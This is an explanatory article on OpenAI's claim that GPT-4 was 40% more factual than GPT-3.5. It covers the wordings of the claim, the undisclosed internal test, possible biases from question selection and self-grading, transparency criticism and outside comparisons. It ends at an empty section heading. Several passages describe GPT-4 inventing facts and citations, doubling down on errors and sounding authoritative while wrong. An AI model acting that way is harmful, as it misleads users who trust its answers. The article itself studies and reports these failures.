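# OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on factual accuracy

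## What did OpenAI claim about GPT-4's factual accuracy?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. The American company OpenAI released it on March 14, 2023. That day, Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described it as an update to the technology behind OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which had previously run on GPT-3.5. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months adjusting and testing it before the release.

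When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it reported that the model scored 40% higher than the latest GPT-3.5 for factual accuracy on a set of internal tests. In separate statements, OpenAI put the gain at 19 percentage points and said GPT-4 was 40% more likely to give factual answers. These statements probably all refer to the same result, but they differ in meaning, and none of them is an error rate for ordinary use.

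### Hallucination and the training against it

The claim concerns hallucination, which is false or unsupported content that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI measured two kinds and defined them in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and the measures taken against them. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, such as a wrong date for a treaty, made without reference to any supplied text. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when someone tells the model to use only a supplied text and the model adds information that the text does not contain, such as an extra detail in a summary of an article. The added detail counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

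Developers measure either kind with a factuality evaluation, a set of questions with a grading rule that shows how often a model's answers are true. OpenAI described its own evaluations as adversarially designed, meaning the questions were chosen or written because models tend to get them wrong. Models should therefore score lower on them than on the questions people usually ask.

OpenAI attributed part of the improvement to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which follows the initial training on text. In OpenAI's description, people first write examples of good responses, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's outputs from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which output a person would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the main model towards outputs that the reward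 model scores highly.

OpenAI adapted this procedure to each kind of hallucination. For the open-domain kind, it trained the reward model on ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as not factual, along with further comparisons from human labelers. For the closed-domain kind, it used GPT-4 to generate the training data. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times if it still found hallucinations. Each successful rewrite produced a pair of answers, one worse and one better, to train the reward model. Because GPT-4 checked its own answers, an error it could not detect would have stayed in the better one.

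### The wordings of the claim

OpenAI wrote on its launch page that GPT-4 "scores 40% higher" than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's own adversarial tests of factuality. The longer *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released alongside it, contains almost the same sentence but gives the difference as 19 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 50%, for example, is 10 percentage points but a relative increase of 25%.

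The system card also reports a 19-point gain, but describes it as a gain at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, and it adds a 29-point gain at avoiding closed-domain ones. The card does not state outright that its 19-point figure and the technical report's come from the same test, but they very likely do, since the number and the pair of models are the same.

On a shorter product page, OpenAI worded the claim differently, saying that GPT-4 was "40% more likely to produce factual responses" than GPT-3.5, based on its internal evaluations. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), writing for the news-rating company NewsGuard, quoted this version in *Despite OpenAI’s Promises, the Company’s New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently* before reporting their own experiment, which suggested the opposite. OpenAI (2023) later labelled the page as the post that had introduced GPT-4 but left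 the sentence unchanged.

By April 5, 2023, OpenAI had also dropped the qualification. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states that GPT-4 is 40% more likely "to produce factual content than GPT-3.5", without mentioning internal evaluations in that sentence. This presents a result on a private set of difficult questions, published about three weeks earlier, as a general property of the model.

According to the launch page, GPT-4 also followed company policy 29% more often when it answered sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. This 29% is unrelated to the 29 points for closed-domain hallucinations.

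### The chart behind the 19 points

The technical report's evidence for the 19 points is a bar chart of accuracy in nine categories: learning, technology, writing, history, math, science, recommendation, code and business. Each category has one bar for GPT-4 and three for earlier versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, labeled chatgpt-v2, chatgpt-v3 and chatgpt-v4. Judging by the numbering, chatgpt-v4 is the "latest GPT-3.5" of the claim. OpenAI therefore compared GPT-4 with a chatbot it had already revised several times, which is a harder baseline than the first ChatGPT would have been.

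An accuracy of 100% on the chart would mean that the person or model grading the answers had found them all in agreement with the human ideal response, a reference answer written or approved by a person. OpenAI reported significant gains across all topics. However, it printed no values on the bars and no table of scores, so the only exact number is the overall difference of 19 points. Readers can only estimate the gain in a single category, such as history or code, by measuring the bars.

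Other researchers have nevertheless applied the chart to their own fields. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), a paper on climate change and sustainability, reproduces it and recommends presuming similar performance there, while acknowledging that none of the nine categories matches its subject. This is a sensible reason for caution but a weak estimate, because accuracy on questions selected for their difficulty does not transfer to another topic with questions selected differently.

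### How 19 points can be 40%

The two headline numbers are compatible, and together they allow an estimate of the scores that OpenAI did not print. Suppose that both describe the same pair of averages. The gain of 19 points then equals 40% of GPT-3.5's score:

GPT-3.5's score = 19 ÷ 0.40 = 47.5%

GPT-4's score = 47.5 + 19 = 66.5%

On this reading, GPT-3.5 failed 52.5% of the questions and GPT-4 failed 33.5%, so errors fell by about 36% (19 ÷ 52.5). These values are inferred from two published numbers, and OpenAI did not state them.

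Rounding affects these estimates, and how much depends mostly on how OpenAI rounded the 40% figure. The estimates are fairly precise if the true relative gain was between 39.5% and 40.5%, but the range is much wider if OpenAI rounded to the nearest ten for a launch announcement.

| Assumption | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-4 score | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 19 points and exactly 40% | 47.5% | 66.5% | 36% |
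| Both rounded to the nearest whole number | 46–49% | 64–69% | 34–39% |
| 19 rounded to the nearest whole number, 40% to the nearest ten | 41–56% | 60–75% | 31–44% |

The chart allows only a rough check of the estimated averages because it doesn't print the bars' values. Its labelled scale ends at 80%, and both estimates are well below that. If GPT-4 had averaged 80%, GPT-3.5 would have averaged 61%, and the relative gain would have been only 31%. For the gain to be 40%, GPT-4's average must be well below 80%.

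OpenAI may also have calculated the relative gain for each category and then averaged those gains, which gives a different answer from comparing the two overall averages. For example, if a model improved from 30% to 49% in one category and from 70% to 89% in another, the relative gains would be 63% and 27%, with a mean of 45%. The overall average would rise from 50% to 69%, a relative gain of 38%. If OpenAI averaged the gains by category, the estimate of 47.5% does not hold exactly.

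### Higher scores, likelier facts and fewer errors

A score that is 40% higher is 1.4 times the original score. How many errors remain depends on the starting point. Improving from 10% to 14% and improving from 70% to 98% are both 40% increases, but the first removes about 4% of a model's errors and the second removes 93%.

"40% more likely to be factual" can express the same ratio if it refers to a question drawn at random from the test. Otherwise, it is a prediction about the answers people receive in practice, which the test does not support. Most everyday questions are presumably easier than adversarial ones. If GPT-3.5 already answered 90% of some group of questions correctly, GPT-4 could not score 40% higher on them, because that would be 126%.

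A claim of 40% fewer errors would also mean something different. GPT-3.5's estimated error rate of 52.5% would have to fall to 31.5%, giving GPT-4 a score of 68.5% instead of 66.5%. The two scores are close only because GPT-3.5's estimated score is near 50%, where a given gain is the same fraction of the correct answers as of the wrong ones. OpenAI did not claim 40% fewer errors in any of the wordings above, though a reader could easily take "40% more likely to produce factual responses" that way.

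The press also made the opposite mistake and read percentage points as percent. PC Gamer's *New ChatGPT bot is out, promises to hallucinate less* described GPT-4 as 29% better on closed-domain tasks and "only 19% better" at avoiding open-domain hallucinations. Neither figure can be the relative gain, because the scale ends at 100%. A model that gains 19 points cannot have started above 81%, so its relative gain is at least 23%. By the same calculation, a gain of 29 points is a relative gain of at least 41%. The exact closed-domain figure is unknown because OpenAI published no second number from which to calculate the starting score.

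### What OpenAI said about reliability

The same documents include warnings about GPT-4's reliability. OpenAI wrote on the launch page that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable" because it "hallucinates" facts and makes reasoning errors. The company advised great care in high-stakes settings, which could mean adding human review, supplying more context, or not using the model at all. It also said that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong and fail to double-check its work when a mistake is likely. If the estimate above is correct, GPT-4's error rate of about one in three on the internal test is consistent with these warnings.

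The technical report also covers GPT-4's calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct. OpenAI tested this on a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each question, it recorded the probability GPT-4 assigned to each option from A to D. It then grouped these probabilities into bins and compared them with the accuracy in each bin.

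The usual summary of such a comparison is the expected calibration error. It is the average size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, with more weight for bins that hold more answers. Zero is perfect. GPT-4's error was 0.007 before post-training (the stage that includes RLHF) and 0.074 after it, so the average gap grew roughly tenfold, from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

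Post-training made GPT-4's internal probabilities less useful as a warning of error, but this does not mean it made the model less accurate. OpenAI credited the same stage of training with improving factuality. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since a model that assigned 25% to each of four options on every question would be perfectly calibrated but would do no better than guessing. The calibration result is also limited to multiple-choice questions, so it does not measure how confident the model sounds in prose, which is what a ChatGPT user sees.

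Despite the higher score, the GPT-4 system card reported that the model still made up facts and doubled down on incorrect information. It often did so more convincingly than earlier models, either because its tone was authoritative or because the false details appeared among accurate ones. OpenAI said that, counterintuitively, hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find the model correct on subjects they know begin to trust it on subjects they don't know, where they are unlikely to notice a mistake. OpenAI calls this overreliance.

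Users could accept more errors from a more accurate model if they check its answers less often. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 50 of every 100 answers wrong, and a user checks 80 of them and catches every error among those. The user would miss about 10 errors. If a better model gets only 30 wrong but the user checks just half of the answers, the user would miss about 15. OpenAI did not report how much checking its users did. It reported early studies suggesting that the model's cautious phrasing may add to the problem, because users come to trust a system that appears to admit its limits. It also warned that users might pay less attention to such phrasing over time.

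## What is known about the test, and can anyone check it?

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test behind the 19 points, because the company did not release the questions or the reference answers. It described how it built and graded its factuality tests in only a few sentences across the technical report and the system card. That is too little detail to tell whether GPT-4 would have gained as much on a neutral set of questions.

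### How OpenAI built and graded its tests

The chart in the technical report covers nine evaluations, one for each category. OpenAI did not say who or what judged whether the answers agreed with the human ideal responses.

The system card says that to measure open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI collected real-world data that had been flagged as not factual, reviewed it, and created a "factual" set "where it was possible". OpenAI then assessed the models' answers against this set and also used it to help people evaluate them. The qualifier suggests that reviewers could not settle the right answer in some cases. If OpenAI dropped those cases, the test leans towards questions with a clear answer and reveals less about obscure or disputed subjects.

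OpenAI checked for closed-domain hallucinations using human evaluation and GPT-4 itself as a "zero-shot classifier", meaning that GPT-4 received instructions for judging the answers but no worked examples.

| | Nine-category test (technical report) | Open-domain test (system card) | Closed-domain test (system card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 | 19 points | 19 points | 29 points |
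| Source of questions | Adversarial design, no details | Real-world data flagged as not factual | Unknown |
| Standard for a good answer | Human ideal response | Reviewed "factual" set | Supplied text only |
| Grader | Unknown | People, at least in part | GPT-4 and people |
| Number of questions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The matching gain is the main reason to think the first two columns describe the same test. The descriptions are compatible, since a reviewer who corrects a flagged answer has in effect written a human ideal response. But OpenAI did not mention the nine categories in the system card or the flagged data in its account of the chart. If these were two different tests, we would not know where the chart's questions came from.

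The two documents also describe the result differently. The chart shows accuracy, while the system card gives the gain in avoiding hallucinations. A model that replies "I don't know" avoids a hallucination but usually doesn't match the reference answer. If OpenAI scored such replies differently in the two places, the gains would differ unless both models gave them equally often.

### What the missing details could change

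OpenAI published neither the number of questions nor any error bars. Using the averages estimated earlier, 47.5% and 66.5%, the rough 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 13 points either way with 100 questions and about 4 with 1,000. This calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but both presumably answered the same questions, which would probably make the margin somewhat smaller. Chance could plausibly account for the whole gap only if the test had fewer than about 50 questions, which is unlikely for nine categories. The result for any single category is much less certain.

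The scores could also depend on how the grader counts questions that a model declines to answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its accuracy is 60% if declined questions count as errors and 75% if the grader leaves them out. OpenAI did not publish a rule for counting them, but it reported that GPT-4 tended to hedge, so the rule may have affected GPT-4's score.

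It is also unclear which version of GPT-3.5 was the baseline. OpenAI's factuality chart labels the newest of the older models chatgpt-v4, but the system card elsewhere uses names such as gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI did not explain how the two sets of names correspond. The choice of baseline affected the results of a separate test, in which people preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of prompts against one version of GPT-3.5 but on only 61.1% against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

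### How the choice of questions can create a gap

OpenAI also did not say which model it had designed the adversarial questions to defeat. An invented example shows why this matters.

Suppose an old and a new model each fail 30% of all questions, and the new model is just as likely to fail a question that the old one fails as any other question. A tester fills half of a test with questions that the old model fails and draws the other half at random.

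| | Half chosen from the old model's failures | Half drawn at random | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0% | 70% | 35% |
| New model | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The new model scores twice as high, although it is no better overall, because the tester searched only for the old model's mistakes. Choosing questions that the new model fails would reverse the result, giving the old model 70% and the new one 35%.

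A smaller share of such questions is enough to produce a gap like OpenAI's. If the tester took 27% of the questions from the old model's failures, two equally accurate models would score 19 points apart, with the old one at 51% and the new one at 70%.

None of this shows that OpenAI's figure was inflated. The example assumes the models are equally accurate, and GPT-4 may have been more accurate. OpenAI also had about seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, so staff could have written some questions specifically to make GPT-4 fail, in which case the figure would understate its gain.

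Real models also tend to fail many of the same hard questions, which reduces the effect. If the new model in the example failed half of the questions the old model failed, instead of 30%, the gap on the half-and-half test would fall from 35 points to 25. GPT-3.5 scored an estimated 47.5%, so the test can't have consisted entirely of questions it reliably failed.

The bias probably still favours GPT-4, but its size is unknown. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 until GPT-4's launch, so most of the flagged data available to OpenAI probably contained the older models' mistakes, though some of those may have come from early versions of ChatGPT, and the latest GPT-3.5 may no longer make them.

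### Training on data like the test data

GPT-4's training may have given it a second advantage. OpenAI trained its reward models partly on ChatGPT data that users had flagged as not factual, and the open-domain test also began with flagged real-world data. OpenAI did not say where the test data came from, but ChatGPT is an obvious candidate.

The training and test questions can come from a similar source without being the same questions. Developers commonly split a collection in two, train on one part and test on the other. If OpenAI did this, GPT-4 was not trained on the test questions, and its score is a fair measure of how it handles the kind of question that users flagged. The score could still overstate the improvement on other kinds of question, which GPT-4 was trained on less. If OpenAI did not separate the two parts, GPT-4 may have learned some of the test answers, which would be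 a much more serious flaw. OpenAI did not say whether it separated the training and test questions.

OpenAI reported checking whether GPT-4 had seen questions from other tests in training, but it gave no comparable information about the internal factuality test. For the school and professional exams in the technical report, it also scored GPT-4 without the questions the model had seen and reported the lower of the two results. It checked whether questions from public benchmarks had appeared in the training data, and acknowledged that it had not checked the RLHF data for questions from TruthfulQA, a public test built around common misconceptions.

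How much the overlap matters depends on what produced the gain. Kahn (2023), reporting for the business magazine *Fortune*, asked OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, how the company had reduced hallucination. "We just teach it not to hallucinate," Sutskever said. His colleague Jakub Pachocki thought that GPT-4's larger size and the larger amount of training text were part of the reason. Another colleague, Ryan Lowe, described targeted training, which included more examples of accurate question-answering and feedback from ChatGPT users.

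An improvement from size and general training should carry over to unfamiliar questions more readily than one from practice on flagged answers. OpenAI did not publish how much of the 19-point improvement came from each.

### GPT-4 as both trainer and grader

For closed-domain hallucinations, the overlap involves the grader as well as the data. OpenAI used GPT-4 to produce training examples and then used it again to help judge the results. An invented case shows how an error can survive the rewriting process described earlier. GPT-4 has to summarise an article about a factory that hired 200 people in July:

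1. GPT-4 writes a summary stating that the factory hired 200 people in June and that it is in Texas. The article gives no location.
2. OpenAI passes the summary back to GPT-4 with an instruction to list every hallucination. GPT-4 lists Texas but misses the wrong month.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the summary without Texas.
4. GPT-4 checks the new version and finds nothing wrong. OpenAI keeps the two summaries as a pair, with the rewrite as the better one.

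This pair trains the reward model to score summaries without invented locations higher, but not to penalize the wrong month, because both versions contain it.

If GPT-4 then grades the test, it is likely to miss the same kinds of error and so overstate the improvement. Suppose that 50 of every 100 summaries contain a hallucination, and that GPT-4 detects 40 of these. If training removes 30 of the detectable ones, GPT-4 will find 10 bad summaries instead of 40, a fall of 75%. The true number will have fallen from 50 to 20, or 60%.

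Human evaluators can catch this problem, and OpenAI used them alongside GPT-4. But the company did not say which method produced the 29-point gain or how often the two agreed.

The concern applies less to the 19 points. Grading an answer against a human ideal response takes less knowledge, because the grader mainly has to check whether the two agree. It is also unclear whether a model graded that test. OpenAI credited a team in the technical report for "model-graded evaluation infrastructure", so it had the tools for such grading, but it did not say where it used them.

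### What the critics objected to

Most of the criticism in March 2023 was about how OpenAI had made GPT-4, and very little was about the factuality test. The company had written that its technical report would give no further details about the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data or training method. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) collected some of the reactions. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, wrote that the paper disclosed "*nothing*" about the contents of the training set. In *Nature*, *GPT-4 is here* (2023) reported that researchers were excited about the model but many were frustrated by the secrecy around its engineering.

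William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat the day after the launch that academic papers let readers validate their benchmark results, but OpenAI's paper did not. He accepted that a company may keep its methods secret and advertise its product as better, in which case people will take the claim "with a grain of salt". He objected to presenting such claims as research.

Falcon's objection goes too far as a description of the whole report. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could give it the questions from a public benchmark such as MMLU and compare the scores. But the objection does hold for the internal factuality test, because outsiders don't have the questions.

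A more systematic review, *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues, January 2024), gathered comments from 12 reviewers in six countries, with a focus on health care. The reviewers praised the breadth of OpenAI's testing and its account of the model's risks. They mainly criticized the secrecy about training data and the lack of confidence estimates for individual answers. They also warned that a company that audits itself may share its results selectively.

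The reviewers made two other points that bear on factuality, although they did not single out OpenAI's internal test. They noted that people often ask language models questions that need short answers, which multiple-choice exams do not measure. OpenAI's internal test probably did measure this, since it compared answers with human responses, but outsiders cannot check that test, even though it is the evidence closest to ordinary use. The reviewers also complained that OpenAI did not publicly document changes to the model. Without stable versions, even someone who had the questions might not be able to reproduce the original scores.

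The Foundation Model Transparency Index, created by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of openness and offers a standard for judging the test. The index treats an evaluation as reproducible if its data are public, or if the developer describes them well enough for outsiders to build "a reasonable facsimile". The developer must also describe the procedure well enough to resolve any differences in the results.

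Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI: GPT-4* (2024), the index's entry on GPT-4, gives OpenAI the point for reproducible tests of capability because the company used public benchmarks. It withholds the points for reproducible tests of OpenAI's safety measures and of trustworthiness. It bases the trustworthiness score on the calibration result and does not cite the factuality test there, but that test would fail the same standard, because an outsider trying to rebuild it would not know how many questions to write, how to choose them or how to grade the answers.

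OpenAI's score has since fallen by 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reported that OpenAI went from second in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025 among the six companies scored every year. Part of the drop may reflect stricter scoring, because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025. They also assessed a newer model, o3, so the 2025 score provides no new information about GPT-4's test.

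### OpenAI's reasons and the case for private questions

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. Sutskever told Kahn that competition was the main reason, and that safety would become more important as models grew more capable.

These reasons explain the secrecy about architecture and training better than the secrecy about the test. A list of history questions would not show a rival how to build GPT-4, and it is hard to see how it could be dangerous. The test might have some commercial value, since a rival could train its own model on difficult questions with good human answers. Privacy could be another reason to withhold the test if the questions came from users' conversations. OpenAI did not give either of these reasons.

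Keeping test questions private also helps prevent developers from training on them by accident, which can happen when published questions spread across the internet. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results.

Keeping a test private protects it from accidental leaks through the public internet, but the developer can still train on its own questions. If a company scores many versions of a model on the same private test and releases the best one, that version's lead may also be partly due to luck on those particular questions. OpenAI compared versions this way during training on its tests for harmful content, but did not say whether it did the same for factuality.

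Alongside GPT-4, the company released OpenAI Evals, a free framework that made it easier for outsiders to test the model on their own questions and inspect its results one sample at a time. They cannot use it to reproduce the 19-point difference without the original questions and grading rules. OpenAI later published SimpleQA, an adversarial factuality test that others can run.

### What a private test could still disclose

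OpenAI could have explained much more about the test without releasing the questions, as it did for another private test in the same report. That test compared which model's answers people preferred. OpenAI said it used 5,214 prompts from users and sampled one response from each model. Human labelers judged which response the user would have wanted, without knowing which model had written which, and saw the two in random order. OpenAI also listed the kinds of prompt it had removed, such as those containing personal information. Outsiders can't rerun that comparison either, but they can judge its design and build a similar one.

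A similar paragraph about the factuality test would have resolved most of the doubts above. It could have given the number of questions and the score in each category, named the model whose failures guided the selection of questions, and explained how graders treated abstentions. Most usefully, it could have stated whether OpenAI had kept the test questions out of GPT-4's training data. A few sample questions, retired from the test before publication, would have shown how difficult the test was.

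OpenAI could also have let an outside group run the test without making the questions public. It worked with outsiders on other parts of the GPT-4 evaluation. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made a preliminary assessment of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. A group with similar access could have graded a sample of the factuality answers and reported how often it agreed with OpenAI's grader.

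## Did other tests find GPT-4 more factual than GPT-3.5?

When outside researchers gave both models the same tasks in 2023, GPT-4 usually made fewer factual errors, though its lead ranged from zero to 78 percentage points. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but these comparisons are still the best available check on its claim because outsiders can't run its internal test.

### TruthfulQA, the public benchmark OpenAI cited

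OpenAI supported its internal result with one from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, repeated the popular myth that you may develop arthritis.

A model that learns by imitating text from the web can pick up common mistakes along with facts. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in their tests. The best version of GPT-3 gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was a less promising way to improve truthfulness than training them further with a goal other than imitating text.

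GPT-4's results fit that conclusion. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF, but much better after it. The company also wrote that its work against hallucination had raised accuracy from 30% for "an earlier version" to around 60%. It did not identify that version, so the 30-point rise may compare GPT-4 with an earlier GPT-4 rather than with GPT-3.5.

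On multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, by contrast, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF. This suggests that its broader knowledge came from the initial training, while its resistance to popular myths came mostly from RLHF. The two explanations that OpenAI's staff gave Kahn, size and targeted training, may therefore each be right for a different kind of question.

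However, the TruthfulQA gain came almost entirely from RLHF, and OpenAI had not checked the RLHF data for the benchmark's questions. If any were in the data, they could have raised the score.

Lin and colleagues' choice of questions is less of a concern. They tested an initial set on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote another 380 without testing them. The questions therefore target the weaknesses of an older model rather than those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-3.5 may still share more of GPT-3's mistakes than GPT-4 does, which would favour GPT-4 somewhat.

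Critics later found a flaw in the multiple-choice version, the format in OpenAI's published examples. On the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions, because the wording of the options gave away many of the answers. TruthfulQA's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that pairs each correct answer with one incorrect answer of similar length and format. According to *Judging by the Cover*, a basic statistical model can still tell true answers from false ones in this version using six surface features, such as word count and the number of negations.

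Both models were given the same options, so such clues would explain GPT-4's lead only if GPT-4 used them better than GPT-3.5 did. That is possible, since a more capable model may also be better at guessing, but the flaw does not show that GPT-4 used the clues at all. The score therefore reflects both knowledge and test-taking skill, in unknown proportions.

### Public question sets under the same conditions

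Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provided the broadest independent comparison in *GPT-Fathom*. They built their tests on OpenAI Evals, the framework OpenAI released with GPT-4, and used the same settings for every model on each benchmark. They also tested model versions from specific dates, including a GPT-3.5 and a GPT-4 from March 2023, the month of OpenAI's claim.

The March version of GPT-3.5 scored 57.4% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and the March version of GPT-4 scored 79.5%. The gain of 22 points, or 39% in relative terms, is close to OpenAI's 19 points and 40%. Both tests also used adversarial questions about facts. The similar results make OpenAI's figure more believable but don't confirm it, because the questions were different and the flaws described above apply here too.

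Zheng and colleagues also showed each model one worked example before the question. Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to be used without examples, because they suspected that examples would make a model look more truthful than it is. Both models received the same help, so the example affects their individual scores more than the comparison between them.

GPT-4's lead was smaller on questions that nobody had selected for being misleading. Zheng and colleagues used three such collections and gave the models no documents to consult:

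| Question set | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-4 score | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 83.2% | 92.3% | 9.1 | 11% |
| WebQuestions | 53.0% | 60.3% | 7.3 | 14% |
| Natural Questions | 39.6% | 48.4% | 8.8 | 22% |

None of these gains is close to 40%, which is good evidence against reading OpenAI's product page literally, as a claim that GPT-4's answers were 40% more likely to be factual in general. The low scores on Natural Questions may be partly due to the scoring method, which requires an exact match with a reference answer and so can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

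The size of the gap also depended on the version tested. Zheng and colleagues tested the June 2023 releases of both models as well, and the gap on TruthfulQA fell from 22 points to 18, almost entirely because GPT-3.5 had improved by 4 points.

Zheng and colleagues tested both models on MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and found a gap similar to the one OpenAI had reported. OpenAI's scores were 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4, while Zheng and colleagues measured 66.6% and 83.7%. Both of their scores were about 3 points lower, but GPT-4's lead was 17 points instead of 16. OpenAI's account of the two models was therefore accurate on at least one test that outsiders could run.

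### Invented references

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 when researchers asked the models to cite publications. A language model can easily invent an article and cite it with plausible authors and the name of a real journal. These errors are easier to verify than most, because researchers only need to check whether the publication exists.

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had each model write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year university courses, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder then searched for each of the 636 cited works in library catalogues, academic databases and publishers' websites. They counted a work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched an actual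 publication, even if other details were wrong.

By that standard, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of the 222 works it cited, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of 414. The rate fell most for journal articles, from 73% to 18%. For book chapters, it was 70% for both models. GPT-3.5 cited only 10 chapters and GPT-4 only 23, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 had made no progress on chapters, but it does show that GPT-4 fabricated them much more often than it fabricated works overall.

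Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors, such as a wrong date, journal or page number. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references were real and free of substantive errors (57% of its 101 real works, out of 222 references), compared with about 62% of GPT-4's (76% of its 340 real works, out of 414 references).

GPT-4 also cited nearly twice as many works per paper as GPT-3.5, 9.9 against 5.3. The share of cited works that were invented was 67% lower for GPT-4, but the average number of invented works per paper was only about 39% lower, at 1.8 against 2.9.

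*Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* (Chen and Chen, 2023), published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*, reported an even larger gap. Chen and Chen asked both models about learning health systems, which use patient data to improve care, and requested journal articles on each topic they discussed. They then searched for each article in the named journal and on Google Scholar. Of the 162 articles from GPT-3.5, 159 were fake (98.1%), compared with 53 of 257 from GPT-4 (20.6%). The 95% confidence intervals (95–100% and 16–26%) are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

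The two studies found similar rates of invented journal articles for GPT-4 (18% in Walters and Wilder, 21% in Chen and Chen) but different rates for GPT-3.5 (73% and 98%). The choice of topics may be the main reason for the difference. Chen and Chen often asked for eight or ten articles on one technical subject, such as predicting strokes with a particular machine-learning method, and found that narrower topics tended to produce more fakes. They also compared the year, volume, issue and page numbers when verifying an article, so they may have counted some references as fake that Walters and Wilder would have called real but inaccurate.

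### Biographies and legal questions

GPT-4's advantage almost disappeared when researchers counted errors claim by claim in longer texts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models to write biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. An automated system then scored the biographies in three steps:

1. One language model split each biography into short statements containing a single piece of information, such as a person's birthplace.
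2. A search program found the relevant passages in Wikipedia.
3. A second model, the grader, decided whether the passages supported each statement.

The score is the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies a model agreed to write. Min and colleagues described GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, as comparable. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) collected figures showing that the exact scores depended on the grader. With ChatGPT as the grader, GPT-4 led 73.1% to 71.6%. With a grader based on Meta's LLaMA model, ChatGPT led 60.4% to 59.9%. On a third system, which Lage and Ostermann built entirely from openly available models, GPT-4 led 50.1% to 46.5%.

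The second of these results, which showed no improvement in GPT-4, deserves the most weight because that grader's estimates were closest to human checkers' results on ChatGPT's biographies. Min and colleagues had paid people to check an earlier set of these biographies, and they found support for 58.3% of the statements. For the same set, the LLaMA-based grader's estimate was 58.7%, while the ChatGPT grader's was 65.1%.

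Despite the similar scores, the biographies were not necessarily equally useful, because GPT-4's contained more facts and also more errors. GPT-4 declined 12% of the requests and wrote about 61 statements per biography, while ChatGPT declined 16% and wrote about 37. At the first grader's rates, a typical GPT-4 biography had about 44 supported statements and 16 unsupported ones, compared with 26 and 11 for ChatGPT.

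GPT-4's longer answers may also have hidden some improvement. In the biographies that people checked, Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end than at the beginning. GPT-4 might have scored higher if it had stopped after 37 statements, but its users received the full text, including the errors.

Questions about the law were much harder for both models. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested several chatbots with questions about US federal court cases whose answers could be checked. GPT-4 performed best overall but still hallucinated in 58% of its answers, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5. The worst rate was 88%, for Meta's Llama 2, according to the summary in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). The models also often accepted false legal assumptions in the questions. The result fits OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 still made too many errors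 to be of much use for legal research.

### Summaries of a supplied text

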